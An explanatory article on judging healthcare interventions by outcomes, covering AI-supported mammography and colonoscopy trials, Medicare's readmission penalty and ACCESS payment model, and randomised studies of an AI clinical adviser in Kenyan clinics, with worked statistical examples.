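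Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The higher detection rate alone doesn't show whether women benefited. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and women diagnosed with them may have unnecessary surgery. Pathologists can't always tell these cancers from deadly ones under a microscope.

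The main outcome of the MASAI trial was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening had not found and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Suppose AI leads radiologists to find 100 more cancers. The number of interval cancers should fall by 100 if all of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, and stay the same if all of them were harmless. It would also stay the same if they were slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding those early might still help. So a fall in interval cancers is good evidence of useful detection, but the absence of a fall doesn't prove overdiagnosis.

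The table shows the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The first row is calculated from the sensitivity and the number of interval cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
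|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues showed that AI was not more than 20% worse, as they had set out to do, but not that it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and other news reports still presented the 12% as an established reduction. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to confirm a difference that small.

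Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, and there were 11 fewer interval cancers. Taken at face value, these figures mean roughly one in seven of the extra cancers would have come to light within two years. The other 65 or so either would have appeared later or were overdiagnosed, and two years of follow-up can't separate the two groups. The next round of screening could help, because if AI mostly found slow-growing cancers early, there should be fewer left to find.

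The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less informative than it looks because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, which is more than two thirds of the actual gain.

MASAI is still much stronger evidence than the colonoscopy trials. It showed that radiologists could do far less reading without a large increase in missed cancers. Specificity, the balancing measure for false alarms, was unchanged. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how safe screening would be if AI cleared some women without a radiologist.

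Bowel cancers after colonoscopy are almost as common as interval breast cancers. Corley and colleagues found about 8 per 10,000 people a year, compared with about 9 in MASAI's standard group. The main obstacle to measuring them is that the colonoscopy trials are small, averaging about 800 patients each. Researchers who followed that many patients for two years would expect to see about one cancer.

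ACCEPT, the randomised trial that the Polish centres belong to, may eventually provide better evidence on whether higher detection means less cancer. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy* describes studies like it as essential for answering that question. If the simulation is right, a trial would need about 37,000 patients in each group, followed for ten years, to detect the predicted fall in cancers after colonoscopy, and the software will have changed many times by then. Meanwhile, hospitals could report advanced adenomas separately from tiny ones. Advanced adenomas are found in roughly one colonoscopy in nine, often enough for a large hospital to track, and an AI system that mostly finds harmless growths would do little to raise that rate.

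## Medicare's payments for outcomes

Software can raise a doctor's adenoma detection rate without necessarily preventing cancer. An overseer could avoid this problem by paying for the outcome and leaving the method to the provider. Medicare has penalised hospitals for excess readmissions since 2012, and in July 2026 it began to pay partly by results for technology-supported care of chronic illness. But in both schemes, providers can improve their figures without improving patients' health.

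### How the readmission penalty works

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of leaving. Congress created it in March 2010, and the cuts began in October 2012. At first it covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Medicare has since added chronic lung disease, bypass surgery and hip and knee replacements, and will add sepsis in fiscal 2030.

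For each condition, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio, which its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* defines as a hospital's predicted rate of unplanned readmissions divided by its expected rate. The expected rate is what an average hospital would have with the same patients. The predicted rate reflects the hospital's own record, but CMS adjusts it towards the average if the hospital has few patients, because a small hospital's record depends heavily on luck.

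MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example. Suppose 20% of patients with some condition return to hospital nationally, so a hospital with 100 admissions would expect 20 readmissions. It has 24, and the adjustments reduce this to 22. At $10,000 each, the two excess readmissions cost $20,000. The penalty is much larger:

$10,000 × 100 admissions × (22 ÷ 20 − 1) = $100,000

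The formula applies the 10% excess to all 100 admissions instead of the 20 expected readmissions, so the hospital loses five times what the excess readmissions cost. This multiplier is 1 divided by the national readmission rate. If all hospitals halved their readmissions, the multiplier would rise from 5 to 10, and each excess readmission would cost a hospital twice as much.

CMS adds up these amounts across conditions and divides the total by the hospital's payments for all discharges, under the legal formula in FindLaw's *Definitions for the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. If those payments came to $20 million over the same period, the hospital in the example would lose 0.5% of its base payment for every Medicare patient, whatever their illness. CMS caps the cut at 3%. According to KFF's *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, the calculation used three years of data, so a readmission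 in July 2012 could still reduce a hospital's income in September 2017.

Since fiscal 2019, CMS has compared each hospital with the median of hospitals that treat a similar share of poor patients. About half of hospitals will therefore do worse than the benchmark for any one condition, however much they all improve. CMS assesses six conditions, so most hospitals miss at least one benchmark. In fiscal 2021, CMS penalised 2,545 of the 3,080 hospitals it assessed, and the average payment cut was about 0.69%, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *Most Facilities in Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Penalized*.

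### How far readmissions fell

In a large evaluation published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016, Zuckerman and colleagues found that readmission rates for the three original penalised conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while rates for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. The drop for the penalised conditions was larger in percentage points (3.7 against 2.2), but the relative drops were close (17% against 14%).

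Part of the measured improvement came from hospitals recording more of their patients' illnesses, which is called fuller coding. Suppose 20 of a hospital's patients are readmitted and risk adjustment predicts 20. If staff start recording the diabetes and kidney disease that many of the hospital's patients already had, the prediction might rise to 22. The hospital now seems to have 9% fewer readmissions than expected, although the actual number is still 20.

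Ibrahim and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, attributed 63% of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the penalised conditions to increases in recorded severity. Ody and colleagues (2019), in *Health Affairs*, attributed 48% to coding. Much of the coding change probably resulted from a new claims rule rather than gaming. Around the start of 2011, Medicare began to accept 25 diagnoses on a claim instead of about ten, so hospitals could list illnesses that had not fitted before. After also adjusting for the penalised conditions' higher starting rates, Ody and colleagues found no clear difference between the fall in readmissions for those conditions and the fall in their comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about the same amount.

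Hospitals can also relabel a return visit by keeping the patient in a bed for a night or two "under observation", which Medicare counts as outpatient care, not a readmission. Zuckerman and colleagues found that the rate of observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7% for the penalised conditions. If every additional observation stay had replaced a readmission, relabelling would explain 57% of the fall in readmissions. But observation stays rose almost as much for other conditions, and the hospitals where they rose most did not have larger falls in readmissions. Zuckerman and colleagues therefore thought relabelling explained little of the fall, and MedPAC's commissioners agreed in their 2018 report to Congress.

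A later study in *The BMJ* (Wadhera and colleagues, 2019) was less reassuring. It counted all return visits by patients with the three original conditions from 2012 to 2015. Each month, readmissions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges, while observation stays rose by 0.022 and emergency department visits that ended in discharge home rose by 0.023. Total returns therefore rose slightly, even though fewer of them counted toward the penalty. This doesn't prove that hospitals were evading the penalty, because Medicare's auditors were also challenging short admissions at the time, which gave hospitals another reason to use observation stays.

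Medicare's "excess days in acute care" measure is harder to improve by relabelling, because it counts the days patients spend in emergency departments, under observation or back on a ward in the month after they leave hospital. CMS already had versions for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and added one for diabetes in July 2026. However, these measures belong to a programme that pays hospitals for reporting data, so a hospital does not lose money for poor results.

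### Whether the penalties cost lives

A patient who dies at home a week after discharge does not count as a readmission. If the penalty made doctors reluctant to readmit people with worsening heart failure, readmissions would fall and deaths might rise. Three studies of this possibility came to different conclusions.

| Study | Patients and design | Heart failure deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (2018), *JAMA Cardiology* | 115,245 patients at 416 hospitals in a heart failure registry, 2006–2014, before and after the programme | Risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days up from 7.2% to 8.6%, and within a year from 31.3% to 36.3% |
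| Wadhera and colleagues (2018), *JAMA* | About 8 million Medicare hospital stays for three conditions, 2005–2015, in four periods of 30 months | Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose 0.25 percentage points more after penalties began than the earlier trend predicted |
| Khera and colleagues (2018), *JAMA Network Open* | Medicare hospital stays for the same conditions, 2006–2014, month by month | Deaths within 30 days of discharge up from 7.4% to 9.2%, but no change in the trend when Congress passed the law or when penalties began |

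Gupta and colleagues report the most alarming figures, and their registry held clinical details that Medicare's claims lack. Readmissions within 30 days also fell in their data, from 20.0% to 18.4%, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away patients who needed care. But deaths after discharge were already rising before 2010, and a before-and-after comparison counts the whole rise as an effect of the programme.

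The other two studies tried to remove that earlier trend and used similar Medicare data. Wadhera and colleagues estimated it from a single change, a rise of 0.27 points between their first two periods. The rise was 0.49 points after Congress passed the law and 0.52 after the penalties began. Khera and colleagues estimated the trend from monthly figures and found that deaths kept rising at about the same pace. (Some of Khera's co-authors belonged to the Yale group that develops the readmission measures for CMS.)

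An increase of 0.25 percentage points would mean one more death for every 400 patients, or about 800 a year among the heart failure patients in Wadhera and colleagues' data. That matters a great deal if the increase is real, but an estimate this small depends heavily on how researchers model the earlier trend.

Some of Wadhera and colleagues' other results weaken the case for harm. Deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital, did not increase significantly for any of the three conditions. Deaths in hospital had been falling, so some patients may have died at home or in a hospice instead. But most of the increase in deaths after discharge was among patients who had not been readmitted, which fits the worry about hospitals turning patients away.

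MedPAC's commissioners concluded that the programme had reduced readmissions without a net increase in deaths. They argued that hospitals were admitting fewer patients with mild heart failure, so the patients they admitted were sicker, and that death rates, adjusted for this, did not rise. The argument is reasonable, but recording more diagnoses per patient would make risk-adjusted deaths seem to fall, as it did with readmissions.

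Comparisons between hospitals provide better evidence against harm. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017), in *JAMA*, found that hospitals where readmissions fell faster had, if anything, slightly better trends in deaths after discharge. For heart failure, the correlation between changes in readmission rates and changes in death rates was only 0.07, but it would probably be negative if preventing readmissions had been killing many patients. The penalties probably did not cause a large rise in deaths, though a small one remains possible. Medicare could have settled the question by starting the penalties at different times in randomly chosen hospitals.

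### ACCESS: paying for results in chronic illness

Medicare's newer scheme, ACCESS, does include a randomised comparison. It is a voluntary ten-year trial of paying organisations to manage chronic conditions with technology such as apps, connected blood pressure cuffs and video visits. It launched on 5 July 2026 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*) with nearly 200 organisations taking part (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*).

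The scheme has four tracks. The first is for people with high blood pressure, or with at least two of raised cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes. The others cover diabetes with kidney and artery disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression and anxiety. CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* says that tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and quitting tobacco will follow in April 2027.

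AI may play a large part in Medicare's ACCESS model. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes clinicians who use AI to monitor patients and support decisions, and software that delivers treatment directly under a clinician's oversight. One of its examples is AI-guided exercise therapy under a licensed physical therapist. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that the first participants include "AI doctor startups".

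Each organisation must appoint a physician as medical director, but CMS doesn't require any particular kind or number of contacts with patients. The fees would pay for little of a doctor's time. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets them at $360 for a patient's first year in the blood pressure track, $420 in the diabetes, kidney and artery track, and $180 in the other two.

CMS pays half of its share of the fee in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until the year ends. An organisation gets the full amount if at least 50% of its patients have met every target that applies to them. If only 40% have, it gets 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the full amount. The payment never falls below half, so an organisation where 25% of patients succeed gets the same as one where none do, although CMS can expel poor performers. CMS also pays no more for an 80% success rate than for a 50%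 one.

CMS makes a separate deduction of up to a quarter if more than 10% of patients start overlapping care with another Medicare provider, but it applies only the larger of the two reductions. This discourages organisations from collecting the fee while another provider delivers the care.

ACCESS has no outcome results yet. In late November 2026, Medicare was still sending people letters explaining the scheme, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). Organisations can submit final results for depression, anxiety and pain as early as 180 days before a patient's year ends, and for the other two tracks as early as 90 days before, so the earliest possible submission dates are in January and April 2027 respectively. CMS plans to publish each organisation's risk-adjusted outcomes from winter 2028.

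### Which targets are surrogates

CMS calls all of these results outcome measures, but several are surrogates and a few only record that somebody did a test.

| What the organisation reports | Target | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) | Below 130 mm Hg, or down by 15 | Surrogate for strokes and heart attacks |
| LDL cholesterol, if lipids are abnormal | Below 100 mg/dL (70 with artery disease), or down by 30 | Surrogate for heart attacks and strokes |
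| HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, in diabetes | Below 7.5%, or down by 1 point | Surrogate for complications of diabetes |
| Weight | Body mass index below 30 with no more than 5% weight gain, or a 5% loss | Mostly a surrogate |
| Depression questionnaire, if the first score is 10 or more | Down by 5 points | Outcome that patients report |
| Back pain questionnaire on daily activities | Down by 8 points out of 100 | Outcome that patients report |
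| Kidney tests, in diabetes or kidney disease | Results submitted | Process |

The evidence behind the surrogates varies. Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, but the benefit of lowering blood sugar is less reliable. In ACCORD, a trial published in 2008 with about 10,000 diabetic patients, 257 people died in the group whose doctors aimed for near-normal blood sugar and 203 in the group with a looser target. ACCESS's target of 7.5% is much less aggressive than the target that did harm in ACCORD.

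Patients can also meet a target because of illness or overtreatment. Someone who loses 5% of their weight because of an undiagnosed cancer counts as a success. So does an 80-year-old whose drugs bring systolic pressure down to 105 and cause dizziness and falls. CMS says it will look for signs of overtreatment in claims and clinical data, and may expel organisations that persist with it. This monitoring is a useful balancing measure, but it isn't part of the payment formula.

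The patient-reported measures are closer to what people want from treatment, but they depend on honest answers, and the organisation that gives the questionnaire also earns the fee. CMS forbids the organisation to change the wording or preselect an answer. A patient with back pain counts as a success only if daily activities have become easier and reported pain is no more than 2 points worse on a scale of 0 to 10, so a rise from 5 to 7 is allowed.

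### Regression to the mean

Blood pressure varies from day to day. If an organisation enrols people because of a high reading, many of them will have been measured on a day when their blood pressure was unusually high. Their next readings will be lower on average even without treatment, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose the average in the whole population is 130, the people who enrol average 150, and the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.6. If readings are equally spread out each time, people keep on average 60% of their distance from the population average:

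expected next reading = 130 + 0.6 × (150 − 130) = 142

Blood pressure has fallen by 8 points without treatment. If the organisation's patients average 135 at the end of the year, it will report an improvement of 15 points, but treatment produced only 7 of them.

The effect on payment could be large. Suppose everyone starts at 150 and readings in the population have a standard deviation of 20. About 33% of untreated patients would then drop by at least 15 points and meet the target. If that were their only target, an organisation that did nothing would earn 66% of the full fee. CMS's early documents gave a 10-point drop as an example target. About 45% of untreated patients would meet it, and the organisation would earn 90% of the fee.

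Patients in this track also have a weight target, but someone who isn't obese can meet it by not gaining much weight.

Averaging several baseline readings would correct much of this. If the baseline were the average of three readings on different days, and any two readings had a correlation of 0.6, patients who started at 150 would average about 146 without treatment. If the final figure were also an average of three, only about 12% would meet the 15-point target by chance. Another remedy is to use one reading to decide who enrols and a later one as the baseline. The baseline in the example would then average 142, and it would not be expected to fall further without treatment.

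ACCESS requires each blood pressure result to be an average of at least three readings from an approved cuff, and staff can't enter the figures by hand. How much this helps depends on when patients take the readings. Averaging three readings taken within ten minutes doesn't correct for a day when the patient's blood pressure is unusually high. CMS accepts readings taken in a clinic as well as at home, and has a separate rule for people whose blood pressure rises only when a clinician measures it. If home readings show that such a patient never had high blood pressure, the organisation may keep up to two months of fees if it reports this, but loses all of them if it doesn't.

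Organisations also have some choice over which final result to submit. In the blood pressure track, they can report it at any time from 90 days before the end of the patient's year to 60 days after. If the patient's blood pressure worsens after an early report of success, CMS still counts the success. In the example, an organisation that took five separate three-reading averages and submitted the lowest would report a figure about 8 points below the patient's usual level. CMS can ask for the cuff's records and would find this if it checked them.

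### What the control group can correct

Repeated readings account for random variation, but patients may improve for other reasons. Their own doctor may change their drugs, and people who sign up for such a programme may already have decided to exercise more. A randomly chosen comparison group corrects for these effects as well as for regression to the mean. If the comparison group fell from 150 to 142 and ACCESS patients fell from 150 to 135, the difference of 7 points would be a fair estimate of the programme's effect.

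CMS randomly assigns one in ten people who try to enrol in ACCESS to a control group that can't join for 12 months. This is a considerable improvement on the readmission programme, which began at nearly every hospital at once. Because the split is uneven, the comparison is only about as precise as an evenly divided trial with 36% as many people, but that may be enough if hundreds of thousands enrol.

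The control group may be of little use for comparing blood pressure. CMS assigns people before the organisation takes any baseline measurements, and the control group doesn't get connected cuffs, so CMS would have to find their readings elsewhere. The evaluation should be able to compare hospital stays, deaths and spending, because it will use Medicare claims, surveys and other data.

The payment formula doesn't use the control group. An organisation gets paid for the change in its own patients, including any change that would have happened anyway. Medicare could pay most organisations in full, and the evaluation could later find that ACCESS has no effect on health. CMS could reduce this risk by measuring a sample of the control group and raising the 50% threshold if many of those patients met the targets without help.

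### Choosing patients

An organisation can also improve its results by choosing whom to enrol. ACCESS measures improvement from each patient's starting point, so someone whose blood pressure starts at 170 can succeed by reaching 155. This makes it less risky to enrol patients who are far from the target. However, a patient who starts below 130 only has to stay there. CMS normally pays half the first-year fee if all of a patient's measures are already on target, but in the blood pressure and diabetes tracks it pays the full fee if another clinician referred the patient.

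All-or-nothing scoring makes patients with several conditions less attractive, as it does in Medicare's sepsis measure. In the first track, a patient with only high blood pressure has two targets, one for blood pressure and one for weight. A patient who also has raised cholesterol and prediabetes has four targets, but the organisation's fee is the same. If each target has an independent 80% chance of being met, 64% of the first kind of patient will meet all their targets, compared with 41% of the second. An organisation that enrolled only the first kind would earn the full fee, and one that enrolled only the second would earn 82% of it.

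Organisations can advertise directly to patients and ask CMS to approve additional medical exclusions, though they can't exclude a whole condition. Risk adjustment will apply to the results CMS publishes, but the payment formula adjusts only for the patient's starting point.

Dropping patients who do badly is harder, because people who leave the programme or stop answering messages still count as failures, and an organisation can remove a patient only for a few reasons, such as a move out of its area. But CMS leaves out anyone who becomes ineligible during the year. People in hospice care are ineligible, and the exclusions for the blood pressure and diabetes tracks include severe heart failure and advanced kidney disease. A patient who becomes that ill could therefore be left out of the results instead of counting as a failure, and the same presumably applies to one who dies. CMS could close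 this gap by reporting each organisation's deaths and new exclusions next to its success rate.

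## An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics: fewer recorded errors, no clear change in recovery

Medicare will not publish patients' results from ACCESS until 2028, but researchers in Nairobi have already tested whether an AI adviser improves both recorded care and patients' outcomes. Penda Health, a private network of low-cost clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult to check the work of its clinical officers while they see patients. Clinical officers provide most of Kenya's primary care. They are not doctors, and they train by studying for three years and then spending a year as supervised interns.

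### How AI Consult works

AI Consult sends the patient's record, without the name, to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It does this each time the officer finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the drugs. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and details of how Penda's clinics work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three possible responses:

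- A green tick means the model has found no problem.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a danger to the patient, and the officer has to acknowledge it before going on.

The officer makes every decision and can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. The model's only input is the written record, so it can't respond to a symptom that nobody typed in.

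Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives the example of a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool then displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

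*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when officers pressed a button. The physicians judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 of those (58%) officers had put at least part of it into the final note. The physicians also found safety concerns in 547 of the officers' first drafts, but the advice reduced or removed the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed.

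Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the underlying rate of harmful advice had also been 7.8% in that audit, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000. The two sets of reviewers probably had different standards, or looked at different kinds of advice.

### Fewer errors in the records

Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025. It gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics and ran it for the rest without showing them the alerts. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits from the next eleven weeks. A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the records without knowing which officers had seen the alerts.

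At first the alerts made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert that the officer had not resolved. Penda's managers then coached officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The table covers the period from 1 March, when this effort began. Its first two columns are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

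| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history and examining the patient | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so "treatment error" is a loose category. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement would normally make a difference between the groups harder to see, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

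Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that this may be partly due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. Officers in the AI group had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and a similar model may rate the revised notes more highly. An overseer who used AI to grade an AI-assisted service could overestimate its benefit in the same way.

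Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, and only about four in ten answered. Of those whose officers had the AI adviser, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, but more than 95% of the patients who answered were feeling better. Most of these errors evidently did not stop people recovering within a week. Many patients had illnesses that would have cleared up anyway.

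One result shows how poor care could score better on an outcome measure. Patients who received drugs that the physicians thought inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%). Some had probably wanted the drugs. If AI persuades an officer to refuse an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may go to another clinic, and a measure based on such visits would count the better decision as a failure.

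OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. According to a commentary in Devex, *Time* magazine covered the results and people in global development took notice. The figures that spread, 16% and 13%, describe errors in records.

### The randomised trial

The second study was designed to measure what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

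The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with only 90. Two family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which officers had AI. Follow-up was much better than in the first study, but the definition of treatment failure mixes true outcomes with mistakes in care.

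The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, after exclusions that were mostly of people who had seen more than one officer. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

News reports could therefore suggest either an increase or a decrease. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gave the raw figures, 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease. Both said the difference was not significant.

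### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The two groups were similar in size overall, but not at each clinic. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 and 401. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse.

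An example with invented figures shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most of the patients in the AI group went to Clinic A, where failures are more common. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, which mostly means comparing patients within the same clinic.

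Differences between officers may also have contributed. In the raw figures, an officer who sees three times as many patients counts three times as much, but the adjusted analysis keeps a few busy officers from dominating the result. The published results don't include failure rates for each clinic or officer, so readers can't tell how much each explanation matters.

The adjusted figure was the trial's main analysis and is the better estimate, but it is still imprecise. The raw difference is about seven patients. The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, with an interval of roughly 0.81 to 1.43, which overlaps heavily with the adjusted interval.

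Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical model pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. If that average favours AI, most of the clinic estimates will too.

### Better notes, same prescriptions

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with AI did better on diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and completeness (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). An odds ratio of 1.7 means that if half of the notes written without AI reached a given rating, about 63% of those written with AI would.

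But officers did not do better on the specific tasks that Agweyu and colleagues checked:

| | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who got antibiotics | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) | not reported |
| Patients with a fever whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including when none was needed | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
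| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Patients at risk of diabetes who got a test | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |

The fever figures come from only 315 patients, so they do not rule out a considerable improvement. The blood pressure figures are more informative because their interval rules out an increase of more than 8% in the odds of a new diagnosis. This is fairly good evidence that AI Consult did not help officers find many more cases. Few people in either group were tested for diabetes, even among those whom officers had identified as at risk.

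There are general doubts about judging care from written records, and here officers could also copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel was partly rating the AI's writing. That may be why the overall ratings improved when these particular actions did not. Or the improvement may have been real but in other conditions.

Patients whose officers had the AI spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, and the model cost 4 cents per patient. Since officers prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as before, they may have switched to cheaper ones.

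Better advice may also have failed to reach patients because officers rarely followed all of it. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those, so they probably usually acted on part of a sound recommendation and left out the rest.

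In the first study, Penda's managers pushed officers to respond to alerts. In the opening month, before that push, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives of that kind.

The officers without AI may also have been better than usual. The first study ended on 18 April and the trial began on 22 April in the same network of roughly 100 officers, so some of the comparison group had probably just used AI Consult for eleven weeks. During those weeks, the share of visits with a red alert on the tool's first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts. If those officers had learned to practise better, and not just to write notes that avoided alerts, some of AI Consult's benefit would have carried over to the comparison group.

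### Why rare outcomes need so many patients

The trial could detect better notes easily and fewer failures only with difficulty, because good notes are common and failures are rare. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group (n) is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the difference, if it is real, at 80% (the trial's power).

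Suppose AI raises the share of good records from 50% to 60%:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.10² = 384

Now suppose it cuts treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The second change is larger in relative terms, a cut of a quarter compared with a rise of a fifth, but detecting it takes 28 times as many patients. When events are rare, the top of the formula shrinks because rates near zero vary less, but the bottom shrinks much faster because it is the square of the difference. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the general rule that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample.

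| Change to detect | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| Good records up from 50% to 60% | about 400 |
| Treatment failures down from 2.0% to 1.0% | about 2,300 |
| Treatment failures down from 2.0% to 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions down from 0.4% to 0.3% | about 55,000 |

These figures don't account for clustering. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients who each saw a different officer. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by making the trial 50% larger than the formula requires.

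The planners designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, the second row of the table. The first study suggests that this was far too optimistic. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of every kind of error, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients per group to detect that, or about 176,000 per group if errors caused only half of the failures. The true effect could be larger if the tool mostly prevents the dangerous errors. Diagnostic errors fell by 32% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis. The planners didn't have these figures, because the first study's results came out in July 2025, as the trial was finishing.

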